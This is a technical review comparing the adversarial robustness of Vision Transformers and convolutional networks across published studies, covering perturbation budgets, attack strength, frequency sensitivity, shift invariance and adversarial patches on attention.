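Researchers began publishing attacks on Vision Transformers within months of ViT's release. Six papers from 2021 compared ViT or DeiT with ResNets on ImageNet, and their conclusions conflict. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that ViTs add no security. Three other teams found ViTs clearly more robust than CNNs: Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, and Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* that the ranking depended on the attack and the pre-training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues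 (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier comparisons had used large transformers and small CNNs that were trained differently.

The results conflict mostly because the teams tested different things. The table gives the pre-training data in brackets, where "none" means training on ImageNet alone. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images.

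| Study | Transformers | CNNs | L-infinity budget | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | ViT-B, ViT-L (larger collection) | BiT (larger collection); ResNet-50, ResNet-152 (none) | 0.062 | 1,000 that the model classifies correctly |
| Shao and colleagues | ViT-S, B, L (ImageNet-21k); DeiT, Swin-S (none) | ResNets, VGG-16, ConvNeXt-S and others (mostly none) | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1,000 |
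| Benz and colleagues | ViT-B, ViT-L (ImageNet-21k or none) | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 (web photographs or none) | 0.1/255 to 3/255 | Set from a 2017 NeurIPS contest |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | ViT-S, B, L (ImageNet-21k); hybrids with local processing (none) | ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, VGG-16 (none) | 1/255 to 4/255 for PGD and AutoAttack | 1,000 that all models classify correctly |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ViT-B, ViT-L (none, ImageNet-21k or 300 million images) | Five ResNets with 23 to 965 million parameters (same three options) | 1/255 | 1,000 |
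| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S (none) | ResNet-50 (none) | 0.001 and 4/255 | 50,000 |

### At a large budget every model fails

Mahmood and colleagues ran six attacks at a large budget of 0.062, or about 16 grey levels. Three were FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner (C&W). They also ran APGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes, and MIM, whose steps follow a running average of past gradients. The sixth, BPDA, is designed for networks with unusable gradients and replaces the part causing the problem with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They included it to check that the self-attention layers were not making gradients unusable for the other attacks.

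PGD, MIM, C&W and APGD each reduced every ImageNet model to 0.0% robust accuracy. Since PGD alone succeeded on every image, hidden gradients can't have been protecting the ViTs. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, ViT-B-32 kept 1.8% robust accuracy under PGD and ViT-L-16 kept 5.9% under MIM, but C&W and APGD reduced all eight models to 0%.

Under FGSM alone, accuracy was 23.1% for ViT-B-16 and 11.8% for ResNet-50. Transformers were not more robust in general even under this weak attack, since BiT-M-R50x1, a ResNet from the Big Transfer (BiT) family, kept 28.7% with almost the same clean accuracy as ViT-B-16 (79.9% against 80.3%).

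If every model scores zero on a test, that supports the conclusion that ViTs give no protection at that budget. It doesn't show whether one model would have been more accurate than the others at a smaller budget.

### Below one grey level, plain ViTs lead

Benz and colleagues ran 20-step PGD at five perturbation budgets, covering the range in which models begin to fail. They counted an attack as successful whenever the final label was wrong, so subtracting their success rates from 100% gives robust accuracy over all images. The ViT-B/16 below was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, while the ResNet-50 had no pre-training.

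| Budget in grey levels | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | ViT's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 93.0% | −2.3 |
| 0.1 | 77.4% | 64.2% | 13.2 |
| 0.3 | 36.4% | 13.7% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 2.1% | 11.4 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1 |

The lead is real, but it peaks at about a third of a grey level and is nearly gone at one.

Benz and colleagues also noted that some transformers did worse than CNNs at the smallest budget. PGD at 0.1 grey levels had a success rate of 44.9% against a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone and 35.8% against ResNet-50. The gap exists because the success rate includes images the model mislabelled before any attack, which were 20.8% for the ViT and 7.0% for ResNet-50. Assuming those images stayed wrong, the attack fooled the two models at nearly the same rate on images they had first classified correctly, 30.4% for the ViT and 31.0%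 for ResNet-50.

Shao and colleagues found a larger lead for the ViTs with a stronger test, AutoAttack. At a perturbation size of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% and ViT-B/16 kept 39.8%. VGG-16 kept 16.7%, and ResNet50-32x4d, a variant of ResNet-50 with about as many parameters, kept 13.2%. At 0.005 the two ViTs fell to 0.5% and 0.6%, and at 0.01 every model tested with AutoAttack was within 0.1 points of zero.

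The lead did not extend to all transformers. Swin-S kept only 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001, less than VGG-16. T2T-ViT-14, which merges neighbouring patches before attention, kept 12.9%. Shao and colleagues classed both as hybrids and concluded that adding such local processing to a ViT raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. Their results therefore favour plain ViT and DeiT over CNNs, but do not show that self-attention makes models more robust in general.

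### How weak attacks change the order

The ranking of ViTs and ResNets under FGSM can change even when the budget and dataset stay the same. On CIFAR-10 at about 8 grey levels, Mahmood and colleagues measured accuracy under attack of 39.5% for ViT-B-16 and 23.0% for ResNet-56. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) reports the reverse at the same budget, with 22.6% for a fine-tuned ViT and 50.7% for a ResNet-56. In that paper, the attack changed 150,528 values per image on the ViT, the number in a 224×224 picture, and about 3,072 on the ResNet. Having 49 times as many values to alter made the ViT easier to attack.

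Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that, among networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, ResNets were more robust than ViTs under FGSM but less robust under PGD. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially under PGD. The team suspected that the difference between attacks came from ViT's first layer, which processes each patch with a single large linear step. They argued that this step gives the first gradient a pattern coordinated over a wide area, which helps a one-step attack, and that the advantage disappears once the attacker can take several steps.

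Their PGD attack was itself restrained, taking eight steps of an eighth of a grey level with a budget of one full level. A pixel value that starts from the original image can reach the limit only if all eight steps go in the same direction, and one reversal leaves it a quarter of the budget short. Aldahdooh and colleagues similarly used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. With larger steps, an attack can reach the limit early and use the remaining steps to correct its direction.

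Aldahdooh and colleagues' PGD results favour transformers less than their abstract suggests. When PGD could change each pixel by at most one grey level, ViT-S-16 was the hardest model to fool, but the ResNets did about as well as ViT-L-16 and better than ViT-B-16. Part of their case for transformers rests on measures other than the attack's success rate. An attack that changes only a few pixels fooled every model on all 100 images they tried, so they judged robustness by how strongly the attack had to alter each image and how the perturbation was spread over coarse and fine patterns. A model has some advantage if an attacker must change the image more visibly to fool it, but that does not mean the model classified more of the attacked images correctly.

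Attention may also make PGD less effective. Changing a pixel affects both the values a token contributes and the weights other tokens give those values. *Give Me Your Attention*, a 2022 study of patch attacks, points out that the effect on the values can dominate the gradient. It concludes that PGD then treats the attention weights as nearly constant and misses perturbations that would redirect attention. A ViT's score under PGD could therefore be too high. The known error is modest for plain ViTs at 0.001 but very large for Swin-S. In Shao and colleagues' tests, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered ViT-S/16's score from 55.4% to 48.1%.

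### A matched pair

Transformers had differed from convolutional networks in size and training as well as architecture, and Bai and colleagues wanted to remove those differences. They trained DeiT-S, with about 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with about 25 million, on ImageNet for 100 epochs each, instead of DeiT's usual 300. They also dropped three of DeiT's usual regularisation methods, which would have been too strong for the shorter schedule. DeiT-S reached a clean accuracy of 76.8% and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

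Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, the usual budget for defended models, both fell to 0%. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error in each figure is below half a point, so the choice of images does not explain the 4.3-point gap. A second training run might still have given a somewhat different gap.

However, the match was incomplete. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent without strong augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, along with random image distortions and two methods of mixing training images. The remaining 4.3 points could come from attention or from these differences. Bai and colleagues' stronger claim, that CNNs catch up when they adopt suitable parts of the transformer training recipe, rests on results from patch attacks and adversarially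 trained models.

Shao and colleagues instead used publicly available weights, each tuned by its designers, arguing that a common training recipe could favour one architecture and handicap another. Their approach is sensible for finding out which available model is harder to attack, but it can't isolate the effect of attention. In their tests, a distilled DeiT-S led ResNet50-32x4d by about 30 points (43.1% to 13.2%), whereas Bai and colleagues found a gap of 4.3 points under the same attack and budget. The models were of similar size, so differences in training probably account for much of the discrepancy between the two studies, although distillation and the altered ResNet design may contribute.

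Results from Shao and colleagues' study alone are enough to show how each factor can change a comparison:

| Factor | Comparison | Robust accuracy | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | ViT-L/16 and ResNet50-32x4d under AutoAttack | 46.6% and 13.2% at 0.001; 1.0% and 0.0% at 0.005 | Why Mahmood and colleagues saw no difference at 0.062 under strong attacks |
| Attack strength | Swin-S and ResNet50-32x4d at 0.001 | 40.0% and 28.2% under PGD; 7.9% and 13.2% under AutoAttack | Why the order can reverse between attacks |
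| Model size | ViT-S/16, B/16 and L/16 (49, 87 and 304 million parameters) under AutoAttack at 0.001 | 48.1%, 39.8% and 46.6% | Little in this study, as there is no steady trend |
| Training recipe | ViT-B/16 under AutoAttack at 0.001, with two kinds of training | 39.8% and 59.8% | Why the gap between DeiT and ResNet varies so much |

In the last row, the 39.8% is for a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The 59.8% is for the same architecture trained only on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights that can change slightly with little increase in the loss. Training thus made a difference of 20 points, more than four times the gap between Bai and colleagues' matched networks.

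The evidence on model size is more mixed than the table suggests. Bhojanapalli and colleagues generally found larger models more robust. Bai and colleagues' criticism of comparisons between models of mismatched sizes applies only partly to that study, because it tested ResNets across a wide range of sizes. In Shao and colleagues' PGD test, however, DeiT-S and the four times larger ViT-B/16 both kept 48.9% accuracy at an attack radius of 0.001.

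The two teams also disagree about pre-training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that more data made models more robust to perturbations of one grey level. Shao and colleagues tested two ResNet-type networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, these kept 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy, less than a ResNet-18 without pre-training (14.3%). Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, but it does make pre-training unlikely to explain all of ViT's lead.

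### What the lead is worth to a defender

A lead in robustness at a perturbation budget of 0.001 offers almost no practical protection, because rounding pixels to whole grey levels erases changes that small. An attacker who can bypass the rounding can usually also choose a larger budget, since the classifier doesn't enforce a limit.

In tests by Benz and colleagues, ViT-B/16 was only slightly more robust than ResNet-50 to PGD when the attack could change each pixel value by at most one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. Accuracy fell to 2.5% for ViT-B/16 and 0.5% for ResNet-50.

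In the same study, ViT-B/16 was also harder to fool with the C&W attack, which needed an average L2 change of 0.468, 26% more than the 0.371 it needed for ResNet-50. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, these changes are about 0.31 and 0.24 grey levels per colour-channel value, far too small to see.

Tiny budgets are still useful for research because they distinguish between models that all score zero at 4/255. Researchers can use them to test whether a change in design or training moves a network's decision boundaries slightly further from ordinary photographs. That extra margin is of little use to a defender who has to withstand visible or even barely visible changes.

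### Newer backbones

Later studies have extended white-box tests to newer "backbones", networks that serve as the common base for many image tasks. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, tested an alternative to both convolution and attention. A state-space model reads the patches in sequence and carries a hidden state h from one to the next:

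hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ

xₜ is the current input, yₜ is the output, and A, B and C are matrices, which in recent versions depend on the input. Each patch updates one running state, so computation grows linearly with the number of patches, whereas full attention compares every pair of patches. VMamba scans the image in four directions, and MambaVision combines state-space layers with attention. The table gives robust accuracy under FGSM at 8/255.

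| Family | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 2.3% | 11.0% | 24.2% |
| Swin | 28.9% | 48.0% | 54.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 36.4% | 49.1% | 51.3% |
| VMamba | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| MambaVision | 46.2% | 53.4% | 52.7% |

ResNet-50 kept 30.5%, more than any of the plain ViTs, which again reverses the order Benz and colleagues found with FGSM. The state-space models led clearly only at the smallest size. PGD with 20 steps of 2/255 brought almost every model close to zero. At smaller budgets, Malik and colleagues found the state-space models more robust than ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, so their advantage has the same limits as ViT's in 2021.

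FGSM can make a modern CNN look far more robust than it is. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) tested ConvNeXt-L on ten ImageNet classes, where it had 100% clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.1 (more than 25 grey levels), its accuracy was 89.4% under FGSM but 8.4% under PGD. Even the 8.4% probably overstates its robustness, because AutoAttack reduced the smaller ConvNeXt-S to 0.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.003 in Shao and colleagues' full ImageNet test.

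Many newer backbones learn without labels, for instance by learning to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared several such training methods in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* and found that the better architecture depended on the method. They averaged accuracy over a range of attacks and reported the loss relative to clean accuracy. With DINO, ResNet-50 lost 55% and ViT-B lost 42%. With MoCoV3 the order was reversed, as ResNet-50 lost 46%, ViT-B lost 51%, and a smaller ViT, close to ResNet-50 in size, lost 61%. The averages include universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image and do less damage than changes tailored to each one, so a model with a good average may still fail almost completely under the strongest attack.

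CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, and classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. It needs no labelled examples from the test dataset, but this does not protect it from PGD. In *AGC* (2026), PGD reduced the average accuracy of an undefended CLIP with a ResNet backbone from 53.2% to 0.4% over eight datasets, and accuracy fell to 0.0% on six of them.

The results for DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised ViT, are harder to reconcile. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that it is extremely vulnerable to white-box PGD, even when the attacker ignores the final task and only tries to disrupt the network's internal features. *Beyond Classification* (2025) finds that the small DINOv2 was robust to blur, JPEG compression and loss of colour, but that ordinary PGD ruined its performance on every measure.

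*Backbone is All You Need* (2026), by contrast, tested a detector of AI-generated images built on DINOv2, and white-box PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time, which is still more than half. The paper attributes this resistance to the stability of DINOv2's features and to its register tokens, extra tokens that reduce irregularities in the attention maps. The register tokens are a doubtful explanation, because *Robustness Tokens* tested versions of DINOv2 both with and without them. The difference may instead come from the task or the attack settings. An attack on the detector has only one wrong answer to aim for, whereas an attack on the features can succeed by pushing them in any direction. None of these three studies tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

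## Proposed reasons for the differences at small perturbations

Plain ViTs kept more of their accuracy than CNNs when an attacker could change each pixel value by about a quarter of a grey level. Most explanations concern the fine detail that CNNs rely on, their tendency to treat an object the same wherever it appears, or how a network's output changes with small changes to an image. There is also evidence that the usual attacks are better suited to CNNs.

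### Spatial frequency

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents any image as a sum of wave patterns and gives the strength of each one. Its inverse (IDCT) rebuilds the image from those strengths. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, as in a darkening sky, while high-frequency waves change within a few pixels, as in fur, sharp edges or noise.

Shao and colleagues computed perturbations with 40-step PGD and then removed some of their frequencies:

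x_filtered = x + IDCT( DCT(x_PGD − x) ⊙ M )

M is 1 for each frequency to keep and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For a 224×224 image, the low-pass filter kept a block of 32×32 frequencies, about 2% of the total, with wavelengths of roughly 14 pixels or more. The high-pass filter kept a block of 192×192, or 73%. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels.

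| Model | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16 behind a ResNet | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |

For the CNNs, the high-frequency part of the perturbation alone did nearly all the damage. Both parts affected ViT-L/16 about equally, and the low-frequency part affected it more than it affected either CNN. The model in the last row feeds ViT-B/16 with features from a ResNet instead of raw patches, and its results resemble those of a CNN. Like the other hybrids, it was more accurate than the plain version on clean images (84.0% against 75.7%) but less robust under AutoAttack at 0.001 (27.7% against 39.8%).

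The table does not measure the strongest attack within each frequency band, because PGD optimized each perturbation as a whole before it was filtered. A CNN may look safe at low frequencies only because PGD put little of the perturbation there.

Benz and colleagues filtered clean images instead of perturbations. As they removed more of the high frequencies, the CNNs lost accuracy faster than the ViTs. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on web photographs was more accurate than ViT-L/16 at first but less accurate by the end. When they removed low frequencies, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that CNNs depend more on high frequencies. These tests show which frequencies the models rely on in clean images. This reliance can explain the difference in robustness only if high-frequency features are also easier to attack.

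Self-attention is a possible mechanism because it replaces each token with a weighted average of tokens, which smooths out differences between them. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that the matrix of attention weights is always a low-pass filter. However, it filters variation between tokens, and each ViT-B/16 token covers 16×16 pixels. If an attacker adds the same fine checkerboard to every patch, every token changes in the same way, and averaging the tokens doesn't remove the change.

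Park and Kim (2022) found in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* that attention layers in trained networks mostly weakened high frequencies, while convolutions and the small fully connected networks between a ViT's attention layers strengthened them. Random noise confined to a narrow frequency band hurt ResNet at high frequencies and ViT at low ones. Both models had trained for 300 epochs with DeiT-style augmentation, so augmentation is unlikely to explain the difference. But the test used random noise, which networks tolerate far better than adversarial changes.

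### Shift invariance

A CNN applies the same filters across the whole image and usually averages the results at the end, so its answer depends little on where an object is. This shift invariance helps with ordinary photographs, but Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argued in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that it also gives an attacker more places to act.

They start with two grey images of d pixels, one with a white dot (+1) and one with a black dot (−1), where grey counts as 0. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If it puts a weight of 1 on the dot's pixel and 0 elsewhere, the scores are +1 and −1, and an attacker needs an L2 change of 1 to reach the boundary. A shift-invariant classifier must give the dot the same score in every position, so all its weights must be equal. With total length 1, each weight is 1/√d, and the scores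 shrink to ±1/√d. The attacker can now subtract 1/d from every pixel, an L2 change of only

√(d · (1/d)²) = 1/√d

For a 224×224 image this is 0.0045, less than 1/200 of the change needed before. Singla and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide convolutional network has the same boundary under certain assumptions. A trained CNN came close to this prediction.

Benz and colleagues' toy example also has one image per class. Both images are grey and 224 pixels wide, with a black stripe through the centre, vertical in one and horizontal in the other. The team trained a CNN, a fully connected network and a ViT, each with 4.6 to 4.9 million parameters, on these images. They then searched for small L2 perturbations with C&W and with DDN, another attack that tries to minimise the change.

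| Network | Change found by C&W | Change found by DDN | Appearance of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.55 | 17.36 | Stripes across the whole image |
| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 | Mainly one stripe in the centre |
| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 | Square patches |

The perturbations add faint stripes in the direction of the other class. The fully connected network has learned to respond only to a stripe in the centre, so the attacker must draw one there. The CNN responds to a stripe anywhere, so the attacker can use a smaller perturbation by spreading it over several places. If n separate places count equally, each needs only 1/n of the change, and the total L2 length falls to 1/√n of the original. Four places would halve the L2 length, which is about the difference between these two networks under C&W.

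The ViT's DDN figure of 59.99 overstates its robustness, because DDN missed a much smaller perturbation: C&W fooled the same network with a change of 27.82. The ViT's C&W figure is only 11% higher than that of a fully connected network, which has no attention. The example is therefore better evidence for why the CNN is weak than for why the ViT is strong. Benz and colleagues themselves call the link between shift invariance and vulnerability vague.

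Singla and colleagues tested this more directly by varying shift invariance within one design. They trained CNNs with a single layer of 28×28 filters, as large as the images, on handwritten digits. Without padding around the image, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is in effect fully connected. More padding lets the filters slide further. The share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% without padding to 98% with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD.

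On ImageNet, the evidence is only a correlation between lower consistency under shifts and greater robustness. ViT-B/16 kept the same prediction after a shift 83.5% of the time, compared with 87.2% for a BiT ResNet-50, and was more robust. Both were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. AlexNet was the least consistent of the large CNNs, at 78.1%, and the most robust. These networks differ in many other ways, and the gap between the ViT and the ResNet is small, at under four points.

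Shift invariance doesn't always make a network easier to fool. In one synthetic dataset, the classes consisted of random patterns, and fooling the CNN took an average L2 change of 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a fully connected network. In another, the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, and the CNN was harder to fool, requiring an average change of 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the fully connected network. Shifting a random pattern creates a new pattern that the CNN must also classify, but a shifted wave is still a combination of the same sine and cosine.

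### How the network bends around an image

Papers that credit ViTs with a smoother "loss landscape" may mean that the loss changes more gradually as the weights change, or as the input image changes. Park and Kim found that ViT's loss was flatter than ResNet's when the weights change. Their result doesn't directly explain robustness, because an attacker changes only the image.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, did look at changes to the image. They moved each photograph in a straight line along its FGSM direction, in 50 small steps, and recorded the features in the network's last layer before classification. If d₁ and d₂ are two successive movements of these features, the angle between them is

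θ = arccos( d₁ · d₂ / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖) )

In a network that is linear around the image, θ is zero. θ stayed small for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the features turned sharply during the first steps, and the images with the sharpest turns were the hardest to attack. When the features follow such a curved path, the first gradient soon becomes a poor estimate of the best attack direction.

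To see whether curvature merely hid the boundary, the team first moved the image in a random direction and computed the gradient there. The features then moved in nearly straight lines, and a wrong label was much closer. But the random move was large (0.05 for Swin-T, or almost 13 grey levels), so a short path from the new position does not prove that a wrong label lies within 0.001 of the original image.

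Curvature helps explain why weak attacks make some models look more robust than they are. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN that uses the same activation function and normalisation as transformers, had similar curvature to theirs. In Shao and colleagues' tests at a perturbation size of 0.001, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the larger ConvNeXt-S from 42.4% to 15.9%, a similar kind of drop to Swin-S's.

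Curvature is a poor explanation for why plain ViTs keep their lead under AutoAttack. Kim, Park and colleagues found that a tiny DeiT distilled from a CNN was less curved than the ordinary version and less robust in their tests. But under AutoAttack at 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured higher accuracy for the distilled version at every size: 31.1% against 23.4% for tiny, 43.1% against 30.2% for small and 42.7% against 20.4% for base. If curvature were the main protection, distillation should have made these models less robust.

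### Attacks on phase and magnitude

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that pixel attacks favour transformers because they mainly disturb high frequencies. They attacked the Fourier transform instead, which describes each wave by its magnitude M (how strong it is) and its phase φ (where its crests lie). Changing the phase slides the wave across the image. Their general attack is

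X′ = F⁻¹{ (M ⊙ δ_mag) · e^{i(φ + δ_phase)} } + δ_pixel

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. In the main experiments they changed only one of the three δ terms at a time, and chose it by minimising

λ · L2(X′, X) − CE(f(X′), y)

As in the C&W attack, one term of the objective keeps the change small and the other, here the cross-entropy loss, rewards a wrong answer. The models were compared at equal peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The root-mean-square change is 2.55 grey levels at 40 dB and 0.8 at 50 dB.

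The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack was the strongest against the ViTs and Swin-B. At high attack success rates, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under the pixel attack but more vulnerable under the phase and magnitude attacks. Above 45 to 50 dB, where the changes average around one grey level or less, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets even under those two attacks. The phase and magnitude attacks thus removed the lead that ViTs had under PGD at small perturbations, but made the transformers less robust than the ResNets mainly at larger ones.

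A further experiment combined the phase of one photograph with the magnitude of another. ViT-B gave the label of the photograph that supplied the phase in 33.9% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 2.0%. ResNet-50 almost always gave a label that matched neither photograph, so its low figure does not mean it preferred magnitude. The result is consistent with ViT-B's weakness to phase changes but does not establish the cause.

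### Frequencies before and after adversarial training

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed adversarial images through a low-pass filter and gradually let in higher frequencies. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255, undefended CNNs at first had nearly the same accuracy on adversarial and clean images. Their accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as middle and high frequencies were added. For ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy on clean and adversarial images differed by 10 to 20 points from the start, and adversarial accuracy began to fall at lower frequencies than it did for the CNNs.

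Two CNNs, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, were also adversarially trained, but no transformers were. In these CNNs, the damage after adversarial training came from low and middle frequencies, as it did in the undefended ViTs. Swapping frequency bands between clean and adversarial images confirmed the change for ResNet-18. The frequencies at which a network is vulnerable therefore depend on its training as well as its architecture. Sensitivity to low frequencies can also be a consequence of robustness, because an attacker has to use them once high-frequency changes stop working.

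### Causes, correlations and the choice of attack

Of these experiments, the padding one comes closest to showing a cause, because it varied shift invariance within one design and measured robustness. However, it used a one-layer network and handwritten digits, a very different setting from DeiT on ImageNet. The frequency experiments altered images and perturbations, which gives good evidence of which frequencies each model is sensitive to. They did not vary a network's reliance on high frequencies while holding everything else constant, so the role of that reliance in the ViTs' lead remains an inference. The link between curvature and robustness is a correlation across images and models, and the distilled DeiTs are evidence against it.

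The choice of attack can favour one model family even when the perturbation size limit is the same for all. In principle, a pixel attack can produce every image that a phase attack can, so a perfect pixel attack would be at least as strong at equal PSNR. When the phase attack beat the pixel attack on ViTs, the pixel attack had missed stronger perturbations, making the ViTs look more robust than they were.

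A phase attack directs the search toward low frequencies, because shifting a stronger wave changes the pixels more and the strongest waves in photographs are at low frequencies. ViTs are more sensitive at these frequencies. Shifting a wave of strength 0.2 by 0.05 radians changes pixel values by up to 0.01, while the same shift to a wave of strength 0.002 changes them by up to 0.0001. An L-infinity limit of 0.001 would rule out the larger change, although it may be no easier to see than fine noise when spread over a smooth region. A fair comparison therefore needs several kinds of search on each model and more than one measure of perturbation size.

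## Adversarial patches and attacks on attention

Most of the attacks so far could change every pixel, but only slightly. A patch attack changes a small area as strongly as the attacker likes and leaves the rest of the image alone. If m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where p is the content of the patch and can take any legal pixel values. The attacker may also search for the best location, as Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, do.

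A patch of 16×16 pixels covers 0.5% of a 224×224 image. If it changes each of its 768 values by half the full range, the L2 norm of the change is 13.9, more than twice that of a 4/255 change to every value in the image. Such a patch is easy to see, but an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced printable patches that work in many scenes and demonstrated one on VGG-16. Many studies comparing transformers with CNNs instead use the model's gradients to compute a new patch for each image, which makes the attacker's task much easier.

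### One token under the attacker's control

If a 16×16 patch lines up exactly with the grid of a ViT, the attacker controls every pixel behind one token and none behind the other 195. Self-attention then determines how much that token matters. With the class token included there are 197 tokens, so equal scores would give each a weight of 0.5%. If the attacked token's score exceeds all the others by s, its weight becomes

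eˢ / (eˢ + 196)

If one token's attention score is s higher than those of about 200 others, which all score the same, it receives 50% of the attention when s is about 5.3 and 99% when s is 10. A single token can thus take most of the attention away from the rest of the image, even in the first layer. But attention could also help, because a network that gives a damaged patch a low score makes little use of it.

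Both effects appear in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021). Gu, Tresp and Qin trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S, and the models reached similar clean accuracy (78.8% for ResNet-50 and 79.9% for DeiT-S). The team either damaged randomly chosen patches with natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, or optimised the content of grid-aligned patches over 10,000 gradient steps. The table shows how often each model failed on images that both had classified correctly.

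| Altered patches, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 32 with natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 with natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-S was more robust to accidental damage but much less robust to deliberate attacks. Both models were trained with the same recipe, so the recipe can't explain the difference.

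Cutting the image into patches doesn't seem to cause the weakness by itself. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but mixes them without attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, which confines attention to small windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues also divided the attention scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. In the example above, T = 2 would cut the attacked token's weight from 99% to 43%. This smoothing made the transformers harder to fool and only slightly reduced their accuracy on clean images, which supports the idea that attention is responsible. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defence against patches, gives the same explanation.

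The attack is stronger when the patch aligns with the grid. When Gu and colleagues placed the 16×16 patch at random positions, where it usually covers parts of several tokens, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. They still found DeiT more vulnerable than ResNet.

Moving a finished patch weakens it far more. Patches made for DeiT-S worked on only about 0.3% of images after a shift of one pixel, and on 8.4% after a shift of 16 pixels, which lines the patch up with the next token. Gu and colleagues call the realigned patches "highly effective", which fits the smaller DeiT-Ti (29.2%) better than DeiT-S. This sensitivity is a serious obstacle outside the laboratory, where nobody can place a sticker to the exact pixel. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes an attempt to avoid this problem with patches that need no alignment.

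### Texture patches and CutMix

Bai and colleagues' matched comparison at first gave the opposite result with a different kind of patch. They used the texture attack from Yang and colleagues' *PatchAttack*, which needs no gradients. Yang and colleagues had used VGG-19 to build a dictionary of 30 textures for each ImageNet class. A search program picks a texture, crops a piece and chooses where to paste it on the image, then uses the target model's scores to improve its choices. If one patch doesn't fool the model, the program adds another.

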